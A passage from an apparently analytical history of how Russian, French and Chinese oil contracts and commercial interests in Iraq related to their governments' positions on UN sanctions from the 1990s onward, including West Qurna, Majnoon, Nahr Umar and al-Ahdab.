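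### Companies, ministries and parties

These interests belonged to different Russians, who did not all need the same thing from Iraq.

Lukoil wanted the West Qurna oil field whoever governed Iraq. Its oil allocations were much smaller. According to the Iraq Survey Group, it received more than 65 million barrels and made a profit of nearly $10 million. The CIA's figure for West Qurna was about sixty times as many barrels.

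The state companies had a wider range of projects, most of which depended on Saddam's goodwill. Machinoimport was discussing two further fields in 1997, and Zarubezhneft had signed a drilling venture with Rosneft, another state company. In April 2001 Zarubezhneft and Tatneft, from the Russian republic of Tatarstan, won an $11.1 billion contract to drill in three Iraqi fields, nearly three times the stated value of the Lukoil agreement. The energy ministry negotiated for such companies and sent Baghdad the lists of Russian firms that were to buy oil under the Programme.

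Yevgeny Primakov, a Middle East specialist who had known Saddam for decades, ran the foreign ministry from 1996 to 1998. Notte found that economic cooperation with Iraq increased during his tenure, within the limits of the sanctions. Primakov also mediated between Iraq and the Security Council in November 1997. Besides their interest in trade, Russian officials feared that Iraq's collapse would spread extremism towards their southern border, where Russia was fighting separatists in Chechnya. They did not trust Saddam much, because he had invaded Iran and Kuwait without consulting Moscow. One Russian diplomat told Notte that they still saw him as the guarantor of stability in the region. Such recollections came long after the war, when the disorder in Iraq had made that view look wise.

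Iraqi records also list the Russian foreign ministry as a recipient of oil. If it received any, it had a material interest as well as a diplomatic one.

In parliament, the Communists and Vladimir Zhirinovsky's Liberal Democrats demanded more than the government was willing to do. They could call for Russia to break the sanctions without dealing with the consequences in the Security Council. Iraq allocated oil to both parties, but it spread its gifts so widely that the Iraq Survey Group called them "almost indiscriminate". Saddam's secretary told the group that Iraq had also arranged to pay $15 to $20 million, in instalments from September 2002, to a colonel in Russian intelligence who wanted business for companies her service had nominated. His statement is the only evidence offered for the payments.

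The Iraq Survey Group concluded that this strategy produced "mixed results" at best. Commercial interests gave Russia a motive for supporting Iraq, but its political and strategic interests limited that support. The group relied on captured Iraqi documents and prisoners, so it knew far more about what Iraq offered than about how the Russian government made decisions. Its conclusion does fit Russia's behaviour over West Qurna. The government argued for lifting the sanctions, but Lukoil did not do the work its contract required.

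### The cancellation in December 2002

By 2002 an American invasion looked likely, and Lukoil asked Washington for guarantees that it would keep the West Qurna field afterwards. In December Iraq cancelled the contract, saying Lukoil had failed to develop the field in the five years it had held the rights. Lukoil blamed the sanctions and said it would take the dispute to international arbitration. Most observers saw the cancellation as punishment for Lukoil's approach to Washington, according to The Moscow Times' *LUKoil Snaps Up Coveted Iraqi Field*.

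The timing supports the observers, because Lukoil had been just as inactive in earlier years and Iraq had left the contract alone. The Security Council was about to discuss Iraq's declaration of its weapons programmes, and the CIA suspected that Iraq also wanted to remind Moscow what it could lose by siding with the United States. The CIA's analysts noted that a deputy oil minister had signed the cancellation letter, which would make it easier for Iraq to retract. They thought Baghdad might hint at reinstating the deal if Russia gave it enough support in the Council.

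An unnamed Russian government spokesman responded with a threat, telling the media that the decision "removes one of the main reasons for Russia to oppose military action" against Iraq. Russia nevertheless continued to oppose the invasion, and signed other agreements with Iraq as late as January 2003. This suggests that the contract was not the main reason for Russia's policy.

That is evidence against the idea that West Qurna determined Russian policy, but it does not rule out commercial motives. The CIA estimated that Russian firms still had about $10 billion of other signed or potential contracts with Iraq, and Lukoil could hope to recover its own. An invasion put all of these at risk. The spokesman's remark is also evidence that business mattered, since he volunteered the contract as a reason for Russia's position.

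### What Russia recovered

Early in 2003 a Russian delegation went to Washington to discuss Russia's oil interests. American officials replied that they did not want to shut Russian companies out of Iraq, but made no explicit promises. After the invasion, Russia used its vote on resolution 1483, which ended most of the sanctions in May 2003, to gain a little more. According to Notte, Moscow and Washington reached an understanding that the West Qurna agreement would be suspended rather than annulled, so no other company could sign for the field before Iraq had a new government. Russia also lobbied to protect its supply contracts under the Programme, and in November its officials counted more than $1.6 billion in such contracts that had received priority.

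Moscow tried to use the debt in the same way. In December 2003 the Pentagon barred countries that had opposed the war from bidding for $18.6 billion of reconstruction contracts. When the American envoy James Baker came to Moscow that month to ask for debt relief, the Russians told him that their position would depend partly on their economic interests in Iraq, and he left without a significant result. But the debt gave Moscow little leverage, because Iraq clearly could not pay. The Russian press had reported in the summer that Moscow might recover $3.5 billion. In December 2004 President Vladimir Putin agreed to forgive more than 90 percent of the debt.

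Russia and Iraq reached a final debt agreement in February 2008. Russia wrote off 93 percent of the debt, or about $12 billion, and Iraq was to repay the remaining $900 million over seventeen years. Kudrin linked the write-off to $4 billion of planned investment in Iraq by Lukoil and other Russian companies. Lukoil maintained that its 1997 contract was still valid, but the Iraqi government replied that the two sides would have to renegotiate it.

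Lukoil, a private company, regained the field at an auction in December 2009, when it and the Norwegian company Statoil won West Qurna-2, as the second stage had become known. The new contract paid the companies a fixed fee for each barrel instead of a share of the oil, so if the oil price doubled, the extra revenue would go to Iraq. The Moscow Times' *LUKoil Consortium Closes Iraq Oil Deal* described such terms as less lucrative than production sharing, and they were worse for Lukoil than those Saddam had offered. By then, the Russian treasury had given up most of its claim to the Soviet-era debt.

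Lukoil later raised its stake to 75 percent, and in 2023 it extended the contract to 2045. But it lost control of West Qurna-2 after the United States and Britain sanctioned the company in October 2025 over Russia's war in Ukraine. JPT's *Lukoil Declares Force Majeure at West Qurna-2* reported that Iraq had suspended payments and that Lukoil had declared it could not meet its obligations. In early 2026 the state-run Basra Oil Company took over the field. By November 2026 Iraq had agreed terms with the American company Chevron and expected to sign a contract before the end of the year, according to Lee's *Chevron and Iraq Near Deal on West Qurna 2 Contract* (2026).

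## France: two unsigned oil deals and rivalry with Washington

Lukoil signed a contract with Iraq but could not carry it out, and Iraq cancelled it. The French oil companies Elf Aquitaine and Total negotiated for Iraqi fields of a similar size from 1991 onwards but never signed a binding agreement. France still opposed Washington over the sanctions for most of the decade, so its policy cannot have depended on a signed contract. It may have depended on the hope of one, but France also cared about its standing in the Arab world and disliked American sanctions on other countries too.

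### What Iraq offered Elf and Total

French industrialists and financiers founded Total in 1924 to take over the French government's 23.8 percent share in what became the Iraq Petroleum Company, which discovered the Kirkuk field in 1927. Total lost its Iraqi interests when Baghdad nationalised the oil industry. In May 1991, a month after the Council adopted resolution 687, Total returned to discuss Nahr Umar, a giant southern field also called Bin Umar. Elf opened talks the same year on Majnoon, another giant southern field. This history comes from *Total in Iraq* (2003), a paper by Marcel, an energy researcher at the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London.

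Elf had closer ties to the French state. President Charles de Gaulle created it in 1965 to secure oil for France, and for decades it also covertly carried out French policy in Africa. In 1998 the journalist Airy Routier told a parliamentary inquiry that the state had set up Elf to oppose the American oil companies. His testimony appears in the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport d'information n°1859 sur le rôle des compagnies pétrolières*. The government privatised Elf in 1994, and by early 1999 it owned no shares in either company. Elf faced corruption scandals for years, but Marcel found no evidence of dealings in Iraq like those in Africa.

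Iraq offered both companies production-sharing agreements for oil that geologists had already found. Normally an oil company pays for exploration and loses the money if it finds nothing. If it succeeds, it typically keeps about 20 percent of the field's profit, according to Elf's chairman, Philippe Jaffré. At Majnoon and Nahr Umar the main risk was political. Marcel called the terms the most attractive in the Middle East, and thought that Iraq would probably not have offered them without the sanctions. The embargo therefore helped Elf and Total get better terms, but it also kept them from starting work. Once it ended, they would face competition from American companies, nine of which had contacted Iraq about its fields by late 1997. The French companies stood to gain most if they settled the terms before the sanctions ended and began drilling soon after the sanctions were lifted.

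In return, Iraq wanted the French government to abandon its economic boycott step by step. The talks repeatedly broke down over this condition because neither company could promise how France would act in the Security Council. Iraq pressed hardest when it was in trouble. In August 1992 its army was fighting rebels in the southern no-fly zone, which Western countries had imposed with French support and which contained both oil fields. A senior oil official announced that Iraq was "ready to sign any agreement".

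Marcel cites a bank's August 2002 estimate that the fields would add 10 billion barrels to the reserves of TotalFinaElf, formed in 2000 by the merger of Elf and Total's successor. That would have doubled the company's reserves. Its production capacity would eventually have risen by 400,000 barrels a day, or 16 percent.

These two estimates are hard to reconcile. At 400,000 barrels a day, the company would have needed 68 years to pump 10 billion barrels. A French diplomat put the fields' potential much higher, at 900,000 barrels a day for Majnoon and 400,000 to 500,000 for Nahr Umar, so the production estimate may cover only the company's own share, or only the early years. The reserves estimate seems to cover most of the oil in the two fields, which the Washington Institute put at 13 billion barrels. Much of that oil would have gone to Iraq, so 10 billion barrels probably overstates what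 the company stood to gain.

### Why the companies did not sign

Signing would not in itself have broken the sanctions. According to Marcel, the 661 Committee did not object to agreements of intent as long as nobody provided services or moved money. A company could even have signed an exploration agreement and analysed the geological data outside Iraq, provided it did not report its findings to Baghdad.

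Signing was risky because production-sharing agreements oblige a company to do specific work by specific dates. A company that signed and then obeyed the sanctions would break its contract, and Iraq could cancel the contract for that breach, as it later did with Lukoil's.

A deferred contract can be valued at V × h / (h + r + c), where V is its eventual value, h is the yearly rate at which the sanctions might end, r is the discount rate, and c is the yearly risk of losing the field. As a hypothetical example, suppose that h and r are both 10 percent, and that c is 10 percent for a company that has not signed and 20 percent for one that has signed but does no work. An unsigned deal is then worth a third of V and a signed one a quarter, so signing would make sense only if it secured terms at least a third better than those the company could still get after the sanctions ended.

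At first the companies also expected sanctions to end soon. In January 1993 Christophe de Margerie, who ran Total's Middle Eastern business, predicted that Iraq's isolation would end within the year, and thought that Bill Clinton's inauguration would help. The oil analysts Roger Diwan and Fareed Mohamedi wrote in MERIP that by early 1995 the contracts were ready and the companies could complete them within days of sanctions ending.

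Aubin de la Messuzière, a diplomat who had run the French interests section in Baghdad, described the French foreign ministry's role to the parliamentary inquiry in April 1999. The ministry advised Elf and Total on how to word the contracts so that they complied with the Council's resolutions and European law. It also judged that the political conditions for signing did not yet exist, and both companies followed its advice to wait. It encouraged them to keep negotiating, but warned French firms in general that it would take them to court if they broke the rules on trade with Iraq.

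The companies came closest to signing in 1997. In September Total's chairman, Thierry Desmarest, hoped to complete the Nahr Umar agreement before the sanctions ended, according to MEES's *Total Set To Finalize Deal With Iraq On Upstream Development* (1997). Iraq seemed ready to accept that signing would not commit anyone to breach the sanctions. The chairmen of both companies were due to attend a ceremony in Baghdad, but the French government refused to take part. Then Iraq's dispute with the UNSCOM inspectors turned into a crisis, and the two sides postponed the deal. Late that year an Iraqi official still described both companies as "on the verge of signing". The companies, more cautious now than Desmarest had been in September, replied that Iraq had promised them the fields but that they would not finalise anything until the sanctions ended.

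Elf initialled the Majnoon agreement in 1998 but did not sign it, according to Energy Compass' *Solo Efforts* (2002), which is based on an interview with Iraq's oil minister, Amer Rashid. The US Department of Defense's *European Deals on Iraqi Oil*, a briefing note written after the invasion, described the French deals as agreements in principle with no legal force.

Rashid said he had warned the foreign companies in mid-1999 that Iraq would not wait for them any longer. Iraq then developed Majnoon itself, partly to show them that they would lose their fields if they did not start work. The field began producing in 2001 at 50,000 barrels a day. Elf's caution had kept it from breaching a contract, but Iraq had not waited for sanctions to end before developing the field.

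After the war, Total decided not to contest the possible cancellation of the deals it had negotiated. It later returned to Iraq and, as TotalEnergies, signed a $27 billion energy deal in July 2023, Argus Media reported. Majnoon may go to an American company, ExxonMobil, which signed a non-binding agreement in October 2025 to help develop the field, according to JPT. The French treasury department put the field's output at 240,000 barrels a day, about a quarter of what the French diplomat had expected in 1999.

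### Total's gas contract in Iran

In September 1997, while negotiating over Nahr Umar, Total signed a contract to develop part of South Pars, an Iranian gas field. Foreign companies that invested in Iranian or Libyan oil and gas risked penalties under an American law, known in France as the D'Amato law after the senator who sponsored it. White House spokesman Mike McCurry said that Iran would spend the proceeds on terrorism and that the administration would have to apply the law (Los Angeles Times, 1997). Desmarest rejected that reasoning. He said Total had the French government's backing, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Total's Iran deal sparks row with US*.

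French diplomats had prepared for this quarrel by seeking support from European and Arab governments before Total signed, and a 1996 European regulation already told European companies not to comply with the American law. At a summit in London on 18 May 1998, the United States gave way and exempted the contract from penalties. Elf later signed for two Iranian fields of its own. Aubin de la Messuzière told the inquiry that the ministry had defended the gas contract partly to demonstrate the independence of French policy. In his view, Washington believed in punishing and isolating "rogue states", while France thought that such states could change through dialogue and that isolation made them worse.

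Total, under Desmarest, was seeking large contracts in two countries under sanctions at the same time. The French government backed the company against Washington in Iran, where the only obstacle was American law, but held it back in Iraq, where the obstacle was a set of Security Council resolutions. Desmarest made the same distinction when he told the inquiry that Total scrupulously obeyed international embargoes but did not accept that American laws could bind it. A government that cared only about oil contracts would have had less reason to treat the two cases differently. France had a veto in the Council, and letting its own companies ignore the Council's decisions would have weakened an institution that gave it unusual influence.

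France had commercial motives in Iran too. Gilles Kepel, a French scholar of the Middle East, told the inquiry that the American embargo on Iran had opened a "window of opportunity" for European countries. American companies had to obey the embargo, so Total and Elf faced less competition.

### Iraq and French influence in the Arab world

From the early 1970s France had closer ties with Iraq than any other Western country, and it supported Baghdad during the Iran-Iraq war. By 1990 the relationship had stalled over unpaid Iraqi debts. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, France sent 10,000 troops to join the American-led coalition, and its defence minister, Jean-Pierre Chevènement, resigned in protest.

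Diwan and Mohamedi wrote that French officials resented losing Iraq, their main market in the region, while Britain and the United States shut France out of lucrative postwar contracts. The two analysts nevertheless thought it simplistic to explain French policy by economic advantage alone. In their view, France saw Islamic fundamentalism as the greatest danger to its position in the region and feared that Iraq would break up and Iran would benefit. It also believed that outsiders could contain Saddam Hussein without economic sanctions. France opened an interests section in Baghdad in January 1995 both to regain a voice in the region and to prepare for trade.

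President Jacques Chirac used that opening most visibly in early 1998, when Iraq refused to discuss how UNSCOM would inspect eight "presidential sites" and the United States threatened to use force. *France and the crisis of the presidential sites in Iraq*, a French official account from that spring, argued that an attack would be out of proportion to a dispute over eight sites and would end inspections everywhere else. It also appealed to Arab opinion, arguing that with the Israeli-Palestinian peace process stalled, an attack would strengthen the complaint that the Council enforced its resolutions against one state but let another ignore them.

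Chirac sent envoys to all the Arab countries, received Iraq's foreign minister in Paris and had the head of the French diplomatic service carry two messages to Baghdad. In February the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, reached an agreement with Iraq under which diplomats would accompany the inspectors to the sites. In the official French account, this was partly a French idea, but the agreement had also needed military pressure. The episode gave France a role it could not have had under a policy of isolating Iraq. The account does not mention the oil companies, but this is weak evidence about motives, because an official document explaining French diplomacy was unlikely to mention them.

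### Pressure on the French government

In *French Policy Toward Iraq* (2002), Jacques Beltran, a researcher at a foreign policy institute in Paris, divided the French groups that wanted normal relations with Baghdad into four: supporters of the old friendship, companies, humanitarian campaigners, and public opinion together with the press. He concluded that none of them determined policy.

Iraq's old friends in France had lost most of their support because the great majority of French observers believed Saddam had gone too far in 1990. In both houses of parliament, groups of members interested in Iraq travelled there and published reports condemning the sanctions, but parliament has little power over French foreign policy. Beltran thought campaigners outside parliament, including the Catholic Church, had more influence because they attracted more press coverage.

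In 2000 several organisations flew a group of French and other European public figures, including the former French foreign minister Claude Cheysson, directly to Baghdad to protest against the sanctions. The flight, called "A Plane for Baghdad", took the French government by surprise. Despite heavy criticism from Washington, it neither supported nor opposed the trip, on the grounds that carrying passengers did not technically violate the embargo. The government was not leading the campaign, but was unwilling to lose political support at home by stopping it.

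By 2002, many French people were suspicious of the United States. In one poll that Beltran cites, 83 percent of French respondents believed that it acted in the world only for its own interests. This suspicion helps explain why any French government would have found it hard to return to the American position later, though the poll was taken too late to explain the break of 1994.

### Trade in both directions

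Beltran's main argument against commercial motives was that France traded so little with Iraq. Marcel's figures describe the same trade from the Iraqi side:

| Measure | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's share of French exports | 0.2% | About 2002 |
| Iraq's share of French imports | 0.3% | About 2002 |
| French share of contracts authorised under the Oil-for-Food Programme | 15% | 1996 to 2000 |
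| French share of authorised contracts | 3% | Year before the war |

An export share of 0.2 percent is too small to have mattered much to the French economy as a whole. But Beltran measured trade during the embargo, and French companies were hoping for business after it ended. His figures leave out the two oil fields. They also don't show how concentrated the benefits were, since a market that is trivial for France can be very important to a few companies with good access to ministers. Beltran is more persuasive when he points out that the United States took 40 percent of Iraq's oil exports and France only 8 percent, yet Washington was stricter.

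French companies obtained more than $3.5 billion of contracts to supply Iraq under the Programme, about a tenth of everything Iraq bought through it. Their share fell because Iraq punished France for its diplomacy. Beltran dates the loss of contracts to December 1999, when he says France backed the creation of the new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, although France actually abstained on that resolution, which allowed it to pass. Marcel dates the change to 2001, when France supported the plan for smart sanctions, which would have freed most civilian trade but tightened control over Iraq's oil money. Iraq then moved France below Russia, India, China, Turkey and several Arab states on its list of preferred partners. Marcel's date fits better, because France had kept its privileged place until 2000.

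Iraq bought goods worth roughly $5.5 billion a year under the Programme, so a fall in France's share from 15 to 3 percent would have cost French companies about $650 million a year in new contracts. This is a rough estimate, since purchases varied from year to year. Marcel adds that actual French exports to Iraq remained among the largest of any country, possibly because companies were still delivering goods under earlier contracts.

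### The case that oil did not dictate policy

Marcel and Beltran wrote for a series on US-French relations published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. Beltran's paper appeared in September 2002, as the Bush administration was taking its case against Iraq to the UN, and Marcel's in August 2003, after the two governments had quarrelled over the war. Beltran wanted American readers to understand the French position so that Washington could find a policy the Security Council would accept. He therefore had a reason to stress principle over profit, but that does not make his figures wrong.

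Marcel argued that France had wider interests in Iraq than oil and that its policy sometimes went directly against the oil companies' interests. Her main example is the government's refusal to attend the 1997 signing ceremony. The refusal supports her argument but does not prove it, because it did the companies little harm. Neither could have pumped any oil while the sanctions lasted, and a public signing during a crisis over inspections would have weakened France's case in the Council for ending the sanctions. A government that cared a great deal about Majnoon might therefore have stayed away too.

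The French share of Iraqi trade is better evidence for her case. When France supported smart sanctions in 2001, which Iraq opposed, French exporters lost existing business. Iraq had made clear since the 1990s that it rewarded its friends, so Paris could have foreseen the risk.

The Washington Institute wrote in 1997 that commercial interests "no doubt play a central role" in the campaign to end the sanctions, and supported this with a long list of oil deals and negotiations. But the list also includes nine American companies and several British ones, whose governments wanted to keep the sanctions. An interest in Iraqi oil was therefore not enough to turn a government against sanctions. The French companies differed from the others because Saddam had reserved two giant fields for them, a promise that a successor might not honour.

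Iraq also owed France $4.7 billion at the end of 1990, by the Washington Institute's count. Eric Rouleau, a former French ambassador, dismissed the debt as a motive in an interview published by RFE/RL as *Iraq* (2000). He put it at $2 billion to $3 billion and said the French government did not expect to be repaid in the next 20 or 30 years. He also said Iraq would give its oil fields to whichever company offered the best terms, which might well be an American one. This argument was less convincing because it ignored the promises Iraq had already made to Elf and Total.

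Marcel's own account contains some of the best evidence that commerce mattered. She writes that French visits to Baghdad were meant both to press Iraq to disarm and to win contracts, and that Iraq tied its offers to effective French support. The foreign ministry helped draft the oil agreements while France was arguing in the Council for a gradual end to the embargo. The French official who complained to an Iraqi diplomat in 1998 was trying to protect Iraq's preference for French firms.

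Marie-Hélène Aubert, a member of the parliamentary inquiry, asked Aubin de la Messuzière whether oil influenced French policy on Iraq or whether the policy of dialogue had led to the oil deals. He answered that other countries also had commercial interests in Iraq, that France considered Iraq necessary to the region's balance, and that French policy implied no complicity with the regime. He did not deny that oil had an influence. Jaffré told the inquiry that oil interests did not dictate French policy on Iraq, but added that it was logical for French companies to work in countries with which France had good relations.

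For most of the decade the French government did not have to choose between these aims, because ending the embargo would have helped both the oil companies and French influence in the Arab world. When it did have to choose, in 1997 and again in 2001, it put its position in the Council ahead of its companies. Oil therefore did not determine French policy, but it could still have made the government more willing to accept Iraq's case in the years when doing so required no sacrifice.

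## China: the al-Ahdab contract and the defence of sovereignty

China had less at stake in Iraqi oil than Russia or France. Its companies held one signed contract, for the al-Ahdab field, which had about an eighth of West Qurna's reserves. Its diplomats still argued for ending the sanctions, and much of their argument was about who may use force against a state and with whose permission.

### One small oil field

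Iraqi and Chinese officials initialled an agreement on the al-Ahdab field, south-east of Baghdad, in August 1996, before Iraq had sold any oil under the Oil-for-Food Programme. Iraq's National Assembly approved it that November, and the oil minister, Amer Rashid, signed it on 4 June 1997, according to MEES's *Iraq Signs Production Sharing Agreement With China To Develop al-Ahdab Oilfield* (1997). The Chinese partners, both state-owned, were China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), China's largest oil company, and Norinco, an arms manufacturer. Like Lukoil, they were to pay for developing the field and take a share of the oil.

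The Washington Institute put the deal's value at $1.2 billion and reported that the two companies had committed at least $660 million to development. MEED's *Iraq approves 3bn oil field deal with China* later gave the value as $700 million, which is so close to the development commitment that it may be the same sum.

Al-Ahdab holds about 1 billion barrels of oil, and its expected output was 90,000 barrels a day, compared with 600,000 at West Qurna. The Washington Institute thought the field could bring Iraq $10 billion. At $18 a barrel, al-Ahdab's output would sell for about $590 million a year, so earning $10 billion would have taken seventeen years of full production, even if Iraq had kept all the money.

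CNPC also opened talks on several other fields, including Halfaya, which could have produced more than three times as much oil as al-Ahdab. But an Australian company, a South Korean consortium and a Hungarian firm were discussing Halfaya too, so Iraq does not seem to have made China the kind of promise it had made to Elf and Total.

The sanctions then kept the al-Ahdab contract idle, according to Iraq Oil Forum's *CNPC Lands Service Contract for Iraq's Al-Ahdab Oil Field* (2008). Lukoil lost its contract in December 2002. The Chinese had been just as inactive by then, but Associated Press' *China, Iraq reach $3-billion oil deal* dates the cancellation of their project to after the American-led invasion. This difference supports the view that Iraq was punishing Lukoil for its approach to Washington.

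### China's need for foreign oil

China became a net importer of oil in 1993, after about two decades as a net exporter. Its growing economy needed more oil than its own fields could supply, whereas Russia could do without Iraqi oil. By 2006 China was the world's second-largest oil consumer and was investing heavily in foreign supplies, according to Associated Press' *China, Iraq to renegotiate oil agreement on hold since 1997*.

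The timing is consistent with oil as a motive. MERIP's *The Politics of Consensus in the Gulf* (2000) dates the start of Chinese, Russian and French dissent over the sanctions to early 1994, shortly after China became an oil importer.

But the need for oil explains little on its own. The United States imported far more oil than China and wanted to keep the sanctions. From December 1996 China could also buy Iraqi crude legally through the Programme. China used roughly 4 million barrels a day in 1997, so al-Ahdab's entire output would have covered about 2 percent of its needs, and part of that output belonged to Iraq. China's long-term interest in access to Iraq's larger fields gave it a reason to stay on good terms with Baghdad, but hardly an urgent one.

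### Force without the Council's permission

On the morning of 16 December 1998, Chinese diplomats told the Security Council that China opposed "power politics" and the unilateral use or threat of force. The United States and Britain began air and missile strikes on Iraq that afternoon. In the evening, China's ambassador, Qin Huasun, said of the morning's statement, "These remarks of ours were not without targets," according to the record of the UN Security Council's *3955th Meeting* (1998). He condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter and argued that Iraq and the UNSCOM inspectors could have settled their differences through dialogue.

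Qin made a fuller case on 17 December 1999, when the Council voted on resolution 1284. The resolution created a new inspectorate and offered to suspend the sanctions if Iraq cooperated. According to the record of the UN Security Council meeting, he also attacked the no-fly zones, the areas of northern and southern Iraq where American and British aircraft kept Iraqi planes from flying. He said the Council had never authorised the zones and that they "fly in the face of international law".

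He accepted that Iraq, though sovereign, had to carry out the Council's resolutions, and that some questions about its weapons remained open. But he thought the Council had obligations too. It should approve a precise list of the remaining disarmament tasks and ease the sanctions as Iraq completed them. He asked why Iraq would cooperate if it could see no end to the sanctions.

One of his proposals would have weakened the reverse veto. Under resolution 1284, a suspension of the sanctions would lapse unless the Council renewed it, so a single permanent member could bring the sanctions back by blocking the renewal. China wanted the suspension to continue automatically as long as the inspectors' reports were positive. The United States would then have needed a negative report or a new Council decision to restore the sanctions. The sponsors did not accept the proposal.

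Shichor (2007) writes in *China’s Voting Behavior in the UN Security Council* that Beijing prefers the parties to a conflict to settle it themselves, and is especially sensitive about sanctions and force when its own interests are at stake. Yet China firmly supported UN measures against colonial Portugal, Southern Rhodesia and apartheid South Africa. As a Council member it had never voted against imposing sanctions, and it had voted for those on Iraq.

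China would accept coercion that the Council had approved, but not coercion that Washington and London carried out on their own authority, so its objection was narrower than a general defence of sovereignty. This position also protected China's power, since it had a veto in the Council but no say over American air strikes. China also claimed Taiwan and faced foreign criticism over Tibet, which gave it reasons of its own to resist any precedent for outside intervention. These interests do not make the principle insincere, and China would probably have held it even if there had been no oil at al-Ahdab.

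### Support from behind

China played a smaller part than Russia did with its mediation in 1997 or France with its diplomacy over the presidential sites in 1998. In 1999 it joined them in presenting an alternative to the British draft of resolution 1284, and it abstained with France, Russia and Malaysia when the final text came to a vote (UN Security Council, 1999). Iraq had hoped that one of the permanent members would veto the resolution, according to a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, but it thanked them for abstaining.

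China was willing to cast a veto alone. In February 1999, ten months before that vote, it blocked an extension of the UN peacekeeping mission in Macedonia, which had just recognised Taiwan. It did not treat its interests in Iraq as equally important.

China had good reason to let others lead. If Russia and France were already resisting Washington, China could get most of the benefit with less damage to its own relations with the United States. In 2003, experts told The Christian Science Monitor (*Driving forces in war-wary nations*) that China had no strategic interest in the Middle East, had only one small oil contract in Iraq, and needed American help to become fully part of the world economy.

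This caution also allowed China to break with Russia. In June 2001 China agreed with Britain, France and the United States on which goods the Council would still review under the proposed smart sanctions, but Russia did not. The United States had just released more than $80 million of blocked Chinese contracts with Iraq, as Colum Lynch (2001) reported in The Washington Post, although American officials denied that this was in exchange for China's agreement. If it was, China's business with Iraq had moved it towards the American position.

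### The bombing of the Belgrade embassy

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had hit the building by mistake, but China rejected that explanation. Comparing Qin's two speeches on Iraq, given about five months before the bombing and seven months after it, provides a rough test of whether the bombing hardened China's position.

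In both 1998 and 1999 he condemned the use of force without the Council's permission and accused UNSCOM's leadership of playing a "dishonourable role". In 1999 he also criticised the no-fly zones, which he had not mentioned the year before. He described Iraq and Kosovo as part of the same worrying trend but did not mention the embassy.

Qin's 1999 speech was broader than his 1998 one, but the difference can be explained without the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade. China would have opposed NATO's unauthorised war even if the embassy had not been hit. Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, made the same complaint about the no-fly zones at the 1999 meeting, although no Russian embassy had been bombed. The occasions also differed, since Qin was reacting to air strikes in 1998 and debating a long resolution in 1999.

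China's actions are stronger evidence of the bombing's effect on its policy than its speeches. After the bombing, China abstained on resolution 1284 rather than vetoing it, and eighteen months later it reached the agreement with Washington on smart sanctions. That agreement came less than three months after another crisis, the collision of a Chinese fighter with an American spy plane. The bombing may well have made Chinese officials more suspicious of American motives, but it did not make them take greater risks for Iraq.

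### What Chinese companies sold

Some Chinese companies broke the sanctions that their government was criticising. The Iraq Survey Group described the following deals in its 2004 report, according to The Washington Times (2004):

| Seller | Goods | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Norinco | 200 gyroscopes of a type used in cruise missiles | Agreed in 2000 |
| Unidentified Chinese firm | 10 to 20 gyroscopes and 20 accelerometers for the Al-Samud missile | 2001 |
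| Huawei and two other Chinese firms | Switches for fibre-optic communications | 1999 to 2002 |
| Unnamed Chinese supplier | Rocket guidance software labelled "children's software" | 2002 |

Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure a missile's rotation and acceleration so it can stay on course. A former senior official in Iraq's arms procurement agency gave the account of the 2001 purchase.

Iraq owed Norinco, CNPC's partner at al-Ahdab, more than $3 billion for earlier sales, a much larger claim than Norinco's share of the undeveloped oil field. According to Iraqi documents, Norinco agreed to keep selling military goods despite the debt, and Iraq agreed to repay it in crude oil and petroleum products.

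The Iraq Survey Group found "no evidence" that the Chinese government had approved the exports. Norinco promised the Iraqis that it would hide the trade from Beijing. If the promise was genuine, it is evidence against a state policy of arming Iraq, but Norinco may have made it only to reassure a nervous customer. The firms' links to the state do not prove that Beijing approved the exports, because a large state company can pursue its own profits. A Chinese embassy spokesman said that China had strictly complied with the UN's resolutions on arms technology.

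The fibre-optic work became public first. On 16 February 2001 American and British aircraft attacked five sites outside Baghdad, and the Pentagon identified a fibre-optic network as the target, according to China Books Review (2025). The network mattered because it connected Iraq's air defences, which were firing on the aircraft that patrolled the no-fly zones, and because it carried conversations that American intelligence had previously intercepted by radio.

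The State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, emphasised a different reason for the strikes, Iraq's growing number of attacks on those aircraft, in a briefing published in Scoop's *Is China helping Iraq build a missile system* (2001). American officials also said they had struck on a Friday to avoid hurting Chinese technicians, according to Al Bawaba's *China Agrees to Investigate US Charges on Iraq*.

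The American ambassador in Beijing delivered a formal protest. A Chinese spokesman had at first said he knew nothing of any such work. The government then agreed to investigate and said its rules banned Chinese companies from violating UN resolutions on Iraq. In The Asian Wall Street Journal's *Sanctions Busting* (2001), American intelligence sources named Huawei as a supplier and said the UN had not approved its work.

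Iraq denied the charge too, but a report its own officials later drew up, before the war, listed optical fibre and switching equipment that Huawei had supplied to Iraq's air defences in 2001 and 2002, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei 'broke Iraq embargo'*. The Iraqis had nothing obvious to gain by inventing this, so it is better evidence than the anonymous American sources. The report also listed 80 suppliers from Germany, eight from France and six from Russia.

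Chinese companies profited from these sales to Iraq, but the sales do little to explain China's diplomacy. Ending the oil embargo could have helped Iraq pay its debt to Norinco, but the gyroscopes would still have been illegal under the separate arms embargo.

### The contract's return in 2008

CNPC lost its production-sharing agreement but kept the field. China Economic Review's *Contract to develop Iraqi oil field revived* reports that Iraq's new government began to renegotiate the contract in 2006, and that the two countries revived it after the Iraqi president, Jalal Talabani, visited China, where they also discussed cancelling Iraqi debt. They signed the final version in Baghdad in November 2008, with Norinco representatives present.

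IDSA, an Indian research institute, reported that analysts found it unusual for Iraq to renegotiate the al-Ahdab contract when it had cancelled every other oil deal from Saddam's time. That was an exaggeration, since Indian, Indonesian and Vietnamese companies were also renegotiating theirs. Lukoil, by contrast, had to win its field back at auction the following year.

The new contract was worth $3 billion and ran for 20 years. CNPC held 75 percent of the venture and an Iraqi state company held the rest. Iraq paid a fee for each barrel, as it later did at West Qurna. The size of the fee depended on the ratio of the project's total revenue to its total cost. The fee started at up to $6 a barrel, when the companies had spent heavily and sold little, and was to fall to about $3 as output rose. At the planned peak of 110,000 barrels a day, a $3 fee comes to about $120 million a year.

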